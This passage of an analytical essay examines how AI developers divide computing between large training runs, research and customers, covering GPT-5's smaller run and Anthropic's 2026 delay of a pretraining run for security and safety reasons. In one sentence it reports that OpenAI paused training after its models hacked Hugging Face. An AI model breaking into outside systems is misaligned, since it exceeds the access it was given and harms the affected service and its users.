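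This suggests that a training run at a new size requires not only chips but also the attention of a company's best engineers, who could otherwise be looking for better methods. OpenAI began preparing GPT-4.5 about a year before its training run started. A company with many chips but few experienced people may therefore do better to train several models with methods it knows than to attempt one run ten times larger.

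### What is a private recipe worth?

Private methods seem to matter, though their value is hard to measure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed extra efficiency to companies whose models consistently scored higher than their compute and release period would suggest.

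Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as effectively as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's models used it 2.3 times as effectively. A 60-fold advantage would raise a score of 50% to about 80%, by the study's formula.

These figures reflect teacher models and good datasets as well as secret methods, because the study deliberately counts all of them as part of a company's "secret sauce". Microsoft's best-known models of the period, the small Phi series, trained heavily on text written by OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's total leaves out the compute that went into those models. Counting this way is reasonable for predicting which companies will succeed, but it makes Microsoft's researchers look more ingenious than they may have been.

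Efficiency also varied widely within each company. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th, after accounting for company and date. Some of this variation comes from models built for special purposes, which do badly on a general exam. But it also suggests that a company may not apply its best methods consistently.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and conclude that no company can keep a lead without superior access to chips. That conclusion depends heavily on a comparison between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the study assumes took nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. The chip counts and run lengths that Epoch AI considers plausible give only a few times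 10^26. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the compute the study assumes, scale contributed about a quarter less to the improvement between the two models, and OpenAI's methods contributed more.

The comparison is also between the best models of different years. Compute can explain most of the progress over two years even if methods explain most of the difference between two rivals with similar numbers of chips.

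### Who gets the chips?

A company's researchers may know about a promising method and still be unable to test it. Before 2023, researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI groups, each had a computing quota. David Luan, who had worked at both Google and OpenAI, argued that these quotas were why Google fell behind OpenAI, which was willing to bet heavily on one project. Dean told Latent Space that he somewhat agreed. He had written in a one-page memo that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain, the rest of Google Research and DeepMind were all building separate large models, which split up the best people as well as the chips. Dean credits the memo with starting the Gemini project.

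Compute quotas can hide the value of scale. Suppose a company has 10^26 FLOP for experiments and divides it equally among 20 teams. Each gets 5 × 10^24, so no team can test a method at 10^25, even though the company has enough for ten such tests. If the method helps only at that size, every team will have good reason to reject it.

But researchers at the divided Google also invented the Transformer and found the Chinchilla correction. Quotas let people pursue ideas that a central committee might have refused. OpenAI was better at recognizing which of those ideas deserved a very large training run. A company probably does better to divide its resources until it knows what to scale, and then to combine them in a single large project.

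In a 2026 interview, transcribed by Chiang in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI explicitly reserves a large block of computing for the methods it expects to scale best. He admitted that this isn't always the most efficient use of the chips, since many smaller projects could go faster with a little more computing. But he worries that OpenAI would otherwise spread its chips over everything interesting and never do the most important work. Before giving a method priority, his team asks whether they understand it, whether it should keep working at larger sizes, and whether they can build on it later.

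Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and Dean told Fortune (2024) that this let the company "pool the compute" for one large effort. But the merged unit still had to compete with Google's cloud business for chips. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues estimated in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (August 2026) that more than a fifth of the TPU chips Google would ship through the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic. They blamed Google's slow, timid culture and gave the company no chance of returning to the frontier. That forecast was much too confident, as Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. But the problems were real, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis stepped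 down as DeepMind's chief executive and Dean left the same day.

Meta has reorganised even more often. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the company put Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in charge of a new AI unit. In January 2026 Zuckerberg set up Meta Compute to expand the company's computing capacity, and The Information reports that its two heads answer directly to him. By March he was reportedly reducing Wang's influence and creating another engineering group (NDTV, *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive*). Such frequent changes make it hard to plan a training run that needs a year of preparation. However, much of what outsiders know about Meta's internal disputes comes from unnamed employees, and people who lost influence may be the most willing to talk.

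Several of Anthropic's founders, including Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper. Amodei has said in interviews that he wrote a document in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that clever techniques matter much less than computing, data and a few other basic ingredients. The leaders' faith in scale evidently hasn't stopped them from valuing other uses of their chips. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP and believes that it is more efficient than its rivals.

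### What teams measure and reward

Developers tend to get better at whatever they measure. For years OpenAI used hard mathematics problems to guide its work on reasoning models, because a researcher can usually tell whether a model has solved one. Pachocki says that coding products were a secondary priority while Anthropic was building its lead in that market. He is now moving OpenAI towards tests of whether models are useful in real work, including AI research. The two companies could have had equally good researchers and still chosen different methods, because a method that helps a model with mathematical proofs may do little to help it edit a large program.

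How long a company waits before judging its researchers also affects what they try. Pachocki says a research manager normally tries not to focus too much on the quality of the next model, since the most valuable ideas may take years. He thinks AI has changed this because a better model now speeds up all of OpenAI's other research, which makes short-term improvements worth more than they used to be. This is a good reason to favour methods that work soon, but it could also lead a company to neglect a slower idea that would eventually have been more efficient.

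There is less direct evidence about promotion. A researcher whose career depends on first-author papers has good reason to lead a small project instead of joining several hundred people on a large training run. Secrecy weakens that incentive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The delay keeps methods from competitors but makes the company less attractive to people who want public credit for their work.

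Companies also respond differently when training goes badly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team expected to start its run with unresolved problems and fixed them during training. Several fixes made training much faster, which cut the expected time to finish from as much as two years to a manageable length. A company that punished managers for launching an imperfect run would probably have waited longer or chosen a smaller model. But a team that always expects to fix problems later may keep spending money on a run it should stop.

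### Three views of scale

Researchers' broader beliefs also influence which ideas they think are worth testing. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He pointed to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had spent years encoding expertise that later proved unnecessary.

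Google's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad is a recent example. In 2024, Google used specialized systems, including one for geometry and one that wrote proofs in the formal language Lean. A year later, it used a single general model, which Dean describes as roughly the production version of Gemini with somewhat more computing power to produce answers.

Sutton's argument concerns what wins over decades, so it gives a company little help in deciding how to use its chips this year. It is also no argument against research, since researchers have to develop the methods that make good use of computing. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) supported scale as firmly as anyone did, but believing in scale wasn't enough to determine how to divide computing between parameters and text.

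In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that an idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software that people already have, even if another idea is better in principle. Neural networks lacked suitable chips for decades. In 1990, Dean wrote his undergraduate thesis on training them, but his department's 32-processor computer was far too small to produce useful results.

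Hooker's point makes Sutton's evidence harder to interpret, because a method may appear to scale well partly because companies have designed their chips for it. A developer that has ordered billions of dollars of these chips will prefer methods that run well on them. That can be the right decision for the next model, as when Microsoft rejected a design that ran more slowly on its chips. But if every company tests new ideas on chips built for Transformers, the industry could miss a method that would be much more efficient on different hardware.

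Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the industry has become too uniform. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, now with much larger computers. He argued that companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale alone would transform what models can do. He noted that researchers had developed the Transformer on no more than 64 of the GPUs available in 2017.

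Sutskever has an interest in this view, since his company has far fewer chips than OpenAI. His example shows only that someone can find a great idea with little computing power. Google's researchers invented the Transformer without a large training run, but the industry needed many large runs to learn how useful it was. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute fits his prediction that research would matter more. But Anthropic's researchers relied on AI models that need a lot of computing power, so the finding doesn't clearly show that ideas matter more than scale.

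### If know-how matters, why are the leaders so close?

A sceptic could accept all of these stories and still doubt that they matter much. GPT-6.2 Astra is only 3 points behind Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index, and the order isn't stable. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index in September. Researchers also move between companies and take their knowledge with them. Axios reports that Gemini's co-lead and several other top researchers left Google for competitors.

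Methods spread quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic group that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. SemiAnalysis found that in each generation, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model.

Even if every secret leaks, a company that keeps finding new ones can stay ahead. Suppose a leader's methods improve threefold a year and a rival learns each one six months late. The leader's training will always be about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If methods improve tenfold a year, it will be about 3.2 times as efficient. With a three-month delay, these figures fall to 1.3 and 1.8. Real rivals also find methods that the leader lacks, so the true difference is probably smaller.

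A difference of this size can be almost invisible in benchmark scores. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that models tend to converge on any test with a maximum score, even if one developer's compute grows much faster. They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. At that rate, training that is four times as efficient cuts errors by only about 19%, which would raise a score from 90% to about 92%. Capability indexes lack this ceiling, so near-equal index scores are better evidence that the leaders are close.

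However, companies with equally capable models may not have equal know-how, since one can make up for weaker methods with more compute. Looking only at the leaders also leaves out companies such as xAI, which had the chips but fell behind.

Staff moves don't necessarily close the gaps in know-how between developers either, because the richest developers can usually outbid the others. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. A researcher who changes jobs can bring knowledge of a data mixture or a failed experiment, but not the old employer's software or its way of allocating chips.

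Meta has tried to use money to make up for missing know-how. It had plenty of chips in 2025 and hired researchers from its rivals on very generous terms. About a year after Wang's arrival, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) described Muse Spark as the company's most credible model yet, but also reported early research problems and difficult internal politics. Meta therefore acquired much of the know-how it lacked, but doing so took about a year, which is a long time if effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, as Toby Ord estimates.

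## How can an outsider tell a strategy from a constraint?

When a developer trains a new model with less computing power than its last one, an outsider can't tell why from the size of the run alone, and the company usually gives either no reason or a flattering one. The company may have chosen the smaller run because it had a better use for its chips. It may have wanted a larger run but lacked the chips. It may have attempted a larger run that went wrong, and released a smaller model instead. Or its researchers may be following a rule that nobody has questioned for years.

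A choice is a strategy if the company would have made it even when it could rent plenty of chips at the market price, and the result of a constraint if more chips, or a fix for a technical fault, would have changed it. Nobody can observe what the company would have done in other circumstances, but its circumstances keep changing, and outsiders can watch how it responds.

If a company pays more than the usual rent for chips, as Anthropic seems to have done in its deal with SpaceX, it is probably short of them. But a high price doesn't show that the shortage limited its training runs. The company may have wanted the chips for customers, and it might have kept its training runs small even with more chips.

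### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | More chips arrive | A rival publishes a better method | Leaders change | Chip rents fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Runs stay about the same size, and the new chips go to other work | The company tests it and adopts it if it pays | Runs change only if the new leaders have different goals | Runs grow somewhat, because large ones are now better value |
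| Shortage | Runs grow within months | The company adopts it quickly, especially if it saves chips | Nothing changes until chips arrive | Runs grow only if there are chips to rent |
| Technical failure | The company may try again, but fails until it finds the fault | Large runs resume if the method fixes the fault | Little changes, unless the new leaders bring people who can fix it | Nothing changes |
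| Habit | The company uses them the way it always has | The company reacts late, then changes course without any new chips | Runs may change abruptly | Little changes |

The best way to test whether a chip shortage explains a developer's choice is to see if the choice changes when more chips arrive. If habit is the suspected cause, the best test is whether the choice changes under new leaders. A company that changes its methods while its chip supply stays the same, as developers did after the Chinchilla correction in 2022, also shows that its old methods were a habit.

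These are only tendencies, and several of the events often happen together. When many new data centres open, chips arrive and rents may fall in the same quarter. A company that then trains a larger model might have been short of chips, or might have planned to wait for a lower price.

### A worked example

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to turn such predictions into an opinion. This means multiplying how likely each explanation seemed before the event by the probability of the event if that explanation is true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

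Leaving habit aside, we can start by treating strategy, a chip shortage and technical failure as equally likely reasons for a company's small training runs. The company then gets new chips and returns to large runs. The probability of that return was perhaps 0.2 if small runs were a strategy. It was 0.8 if chips were short, and no higher because the company might have had a more urgent use for the new ones. It was 0.4 if there was a technical failure, because the engineers might not have found the fault by then.

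| Explanation | Before | Probability of a return to large runs | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Shortage | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 57% |
| Failure | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 29% |

So one fairly clear event makes shortage the most likely explanation, but there is still a 43% chance that it is wrong. If the company had kept its runs small after the chips arrived, the same method would have given 50% for strategy, 12.5% for shortage and 37.5% for failure.

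The result also depends on the starting opinion. Someone who initially thought strategy was 60% likely, and shortage and failure 20% each, would end up at 33% for strategy, 44% for shortage and 22% for failure.

An outsider can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose two newspapers report the return to large runs, both relying on one leaked memo. A reader who updates once for each report will put the probability of a shortage at 76% instead of 57%, although the second report adds no new evidence. This happens often with AI companies because many articles about their training rely on a handful of leaks and a few analysts who read one another.

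### Why was GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That summer it released GPT-5, which it had trained with less computing power. OpenAI's pretraining loss then stayed nearly flat until early 2026, when it began to fall steeply. There are three competing explanations: RL gave more ability per FLOP, OpenAI lacked the chips and memory to use a large model, or its large pretraining runs had failed.

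The scores Kaplan published support the RL account. IT之家 reports that o3 scored 149 on AECI and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902). GPT-4o had scored 127, so OpenAI gained 10 points from a much larger pretraining run and 22 from heavy RL. Transformer reports that for a time, work on reasoning gave gains comparable to those from pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost.

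Other indexes show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier, although the models came out only about six months apart. This comparison slightly favors GPT-5, because GPT-4.5 was already behind OpenAI's reasoning models when it came out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that industry-wide progress accelerated at roughly the time when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. If RL was working well for every developer, OpenAI didn't need a special reason to use its chips for RL.

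Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected the advantage to be temporary. In a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Researchers at Epoch AI thought that spending on training after pretraining could keep growing at its 2025 rate for only about another year. On this account, OpenAI should have returned to pretraining once the easy gains from RL ran out, whether or not it had more chips.

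#### The shortage of chips and memory

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have needed 800,000 H100 chips for several months, more chips than OpenAI had. If OpenAI used 44% of its chips to serve customers, as one estimate suggests, about 280,000 were left for training and experiments, and even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used most of them.

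That explains why GPT-5 wasn't ten times larger than GPT-4.5, but not why it was smaller. OpenAI had already managed a run of GPT-4.5's size with at most 100,000 chips, and its supply was growing.

A shortage of memory explains this better. Fast links connect the eight H100s in a server, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes together. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's size, but suppose it had 6 trillion parameters in total and stored each in one byte. The model alone would fill more than nine servers, users' conversations would need additional memory, and the servers would have to exchange data over slower links for every token. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips with over 13 terabytes of memory, enough for the whole model, but they were only starting to arrive when OpenAI released GPT-4.5.

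GPT-4.5's price fits this. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost $105 instead of $8. OpenAI stopped offering the model to developers within months.

Memory also makes the RL account harder to separate from the shortage account. A model that is slow and expensive to run is also slow and expensive to improve with RL. RL may have produced larger gains per FLOP on small models partly because OpenAI couldn't yet run large ones efficiently. OpenAI could truthfully have said it chose the best return on its chips, even if it would have chosen differently with better hardware.

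#### The claim that large runs had failed

The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o in May 2024. After Google released Gemini 3, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, while Google had improved its new model mainly through better pretraining. Sam Altman told OpenAI's researchers to prepare for "rough vibes". This remark is better evidence than a press release because it was meant for employees, and a chief executive has little reason to say this to staff if the company's plan is working.

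But GPT-4.5's pretraining run did not fail. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and OpenAI didn't match it in a mainstream model until about GPT-5.5, judging by the readings of OpenAI's chart in thezvi. The disappointment was commercial. You believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster", although GPT-4.5 scores about 4 points higher on AECI. SemiAnalysis's claim could also be literally true without any failed training, because it covers only widely deployed models, which excludes a good model that is too expensive to serve widely.

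Google's success shows that better pretraining was still worthwhile in 2025, at least for a company with Google's chips. It is less clear that OpenAI fell far behind without it. On Epoch AI's capability index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks later, scored 152.0, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's base model had a loss close to GPT-4's, but OpenAI had made up for this by improving the model after pretraining.

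#### What the 2026 fall adds

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 per year afterward. The chips had arrived by then. Altman had said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have more than a million of them online by the end of the year.

This fall in loss looks like the return to large runs in the worked example, but it is weaker evidence because better methods can also reduce loss without a larger run. We would expect some improvement in 2026 under all three accounts: that RL had become expensive enough to make pretraining attractive again, that OpenAI had the chips and memory to use a larger model, or that its engineers had found out what was going wrong. The fall is mainly evidence against the idea that OpenAI had permanently given up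 on pretraining.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* credits long-term research and investment in computing for most of the fall. That is plausible, but it lets the company present three flat years as patient investment. The size of GPT-5.5's training run would be a good check on this explanation. If GPT-5.5 took much less computing than GPT-4.5 to reach a similar loss, OpenAI's methods had improved a lot. If it took about as much, OpenAI had returned to the scale of early 2025 once it could afford to serve the resulting model.

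RL's better returns and the difficulty of serving a large model reinforce each other, and they are enough to explain why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller. Technical trouble with pretraining better explains what happened afterwards, when GPT-5.2 showed almost no improvement in loss even though OpenAI's supply of chips was doubling. But large runs take so long to prepare that some delay after the chips arrived was inevitable.

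### Why did Anthropic postpone a training run?

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its models' weights from theft. It warned that such delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*). On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He presented it as one of Anthropic's first steps towards voluntarily following the safety rules he wants for the whole industry.

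These are almost certainly two descriptions of the same delay, presented to investors as a risk and to the public as evidence of responsibility. A delay can be both, so the descriptions don't contradict each other. But the prospectus gave theft as the reason, while the essay gave equal weight to alignment, which means making the model behave as people intend. Mowshowitz also notes in thezvi that Anthropic said in the prospectus that its call for a slower pace "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

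#### The company's case

Anthropic announced its intention before it disclosed the six-week training delay. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He says no security incident forced the decision, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead.

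Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, where they will join dozens who had already switched, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The staff moves would be hard to invent because the employees involved would know, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have announced the delay without moving its best engineers.

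#### The critics' case

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check that the run would have started in November. They also can't see when the security work is finished, and Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory. When the company slowed some of its work earlier in the year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection applies here too. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, but outsiders could at least see what prompted that pause, because it came after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face.

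Other critics accept that the delay is real but think it is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious.

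Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, which suggests that investors weren't very worried about the delay. The rise doesn't show that they liked it, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, and index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

Anthropic may even benefit from delaying. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He sees this as a way to make rivals behave better, and it may well work. But a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire, so caution hurts the company less than it appears to.

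#### Could it have been the chips?

A chip shortage could also explain the delay. Vladimir Nesov estimates that the postponed run would need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take roughly 480,000 H100s three months at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. Anthropic's largest new supply of chips, from SpaceX, is due to be fully delivered in December. If Anthropic needed those chips for the run, January may have been the earliest sensible date anyway, and the delay would have made little difference to the company.

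The idea that chips caused the delay is only a guess based on the timing. Anthropic had known the delivery schedule for months and, by its own account, still planned to start in November. If the guess is right, either a delivery slipped or the company decided to start later with more chips.

Anthropic's actions in January should help show whether it delayed the run for chips or for safety. If it was waiting for chips, the run will start soon after they are ready, however much security work remains. If safety was the reason, Anthropic should be willing to wait even with the chips installed. Leaving 480,000 H100s idle would cost about $200 million a week at $2.50 per chip-hour. The true cost would be lower, because Anthropic could use them for customers or experiments, but a further delay would still be much better evidence of a safety motive than the first six weeks.

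The delay is well established. The staff moves and restricted clusters make it likely that security was at least part of the reason, but they don't show how much Anthropic gave up, which depends on when it could otherwise have started.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much a company would lose by faking them, starting with the most expensive.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | What it leaves open |
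|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Years of payments for chips the company doesn't want | Whether the chips are for training, research or customers |
| Securities filings | Lawsuits and penalties for false statements | Why the company acted as it did |
| Behaviour after a constraint lifts | A training run that the company didn't want, or the loss of one that it did | Which of several simultaneous changes caused it |
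| Audits | The cooperation of outsiders who risk their own reputations | Anything the company didn't show them or won't let them publish |
| Staff accounts | A damaged career, if colleagues can contradict them | What happened in parts of the company the speaker didn't see |
| Public statements | Embarrassment, if the truth comes out | Almost everything |

A company's behaviour after a constraint lifts reveals much more about its reasons than its contracts do, though it is somewhat easier to fake. Nobody signs a contract for over $100 billion of computing as a bluff, so Anthropic's purchases prove that it expected to need enormous numbers of chips. But they don't show how large it wanted its next training run to be.

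Statements of fact in a prospectus are more reliable than warnings about what might happen. Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement about an important fact, so Anthropic very probably did delay a run. But adding a warning is easy and may protect the company in court. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning that safety work could slow Anthropic down is therefore weak evidence that anyone there expected a serious loss.

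Companies may also have reasons to play down a sacrifice. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in thezvi that Anthropic was understating to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The essay may overstate the company's good motives even if he is right that the prospectus understates them.

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. METR could compare Anthropic's training compute with its progress, which an outsider without access could not have done, but Anthropic controlled what was published. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with employee-level access. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but have not fully kept that promise, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who could read dated internal plans could quickly settle the question of the November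 start.

Public statements are better evidence when making them could put the speaker at a disadvantage. Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Sam McCandlish said much the same about Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家. Anthropic also took a legal risk when Kaplan published its loss curve on 4 December. Restrictions on what a newly listed company can say were due to end on 14 December, and Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic to withhold the curve at least until then because investors might ask why the figures weren't in the prospectus.

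Both companies still had something to gain. Pachocki's figures supported a limit based on pretraining loss, which would let OpenAI keep improving its models with RL. Kaplan was arguing against relying on such a limit, and McCandlish's disclosure made Anthropic look unusually efficient. These interests probably influenced which numbers the companies published, but they don't make the numbers false.

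Outsiders have interests as well. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry and benefits from the attention that a striking claim about OpenAI brings. Former employees such as McGrew know far more than most commentators, but may still own shares in the company they left. Epoch AI has forecasts to defend, including one that OpenAI would return to larger pretraining runs. Lifland wants a much longer pause, so he has a reason to emphasise how little six weeks achieves. It is usually safe to believe a claim when people with opposite interests agree on it. For example, Anthropic and its critics agree that the company is still doing smaller-scale research during the delay.

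### When a constraint becomes a strategy

A company that adapts to a shortage may not change back when the shortage ends. Suppose it is short of chips for two years and turns to RL on small models. It hires RL specialists, builds thousands of practice tasks, promotes the people who succeed and sells products that depend on fast, cheap answers. When the chips arrive, its managers may sensibly choose to do more of what the company now does well instead of a large pretraining run. DeepSeek could be in this position if American export controls ended, since it has designed its models around limited hardware.

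The shortage was still the original cause, but the usual test would miss it. In the worked example, a company that had been short of chips had a 0.8 probability of returning to large runs. If it has reorganised around small runs, that probability might fall to 0.4. A return to large runs would then imply a 20% probability that strategy was the cause, and 40% each for shortage and failure. Outsiders learn most from the first few months after chips arrive at a company that has been short of them only briefly.

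A strategy can also produce a constraint. A developer that concentrates on RL because it gets better results may let its pretraining team shrink and its tools fall out of date, then be unable to complete a large pretraining run when it wants one. That could account for some of OpenAI's reported trouble with pretraining in 2025, though OpenAI has published nothing that confirms it. If so, the strategy that explains why GPT-5 was small would also have caused the later failures.
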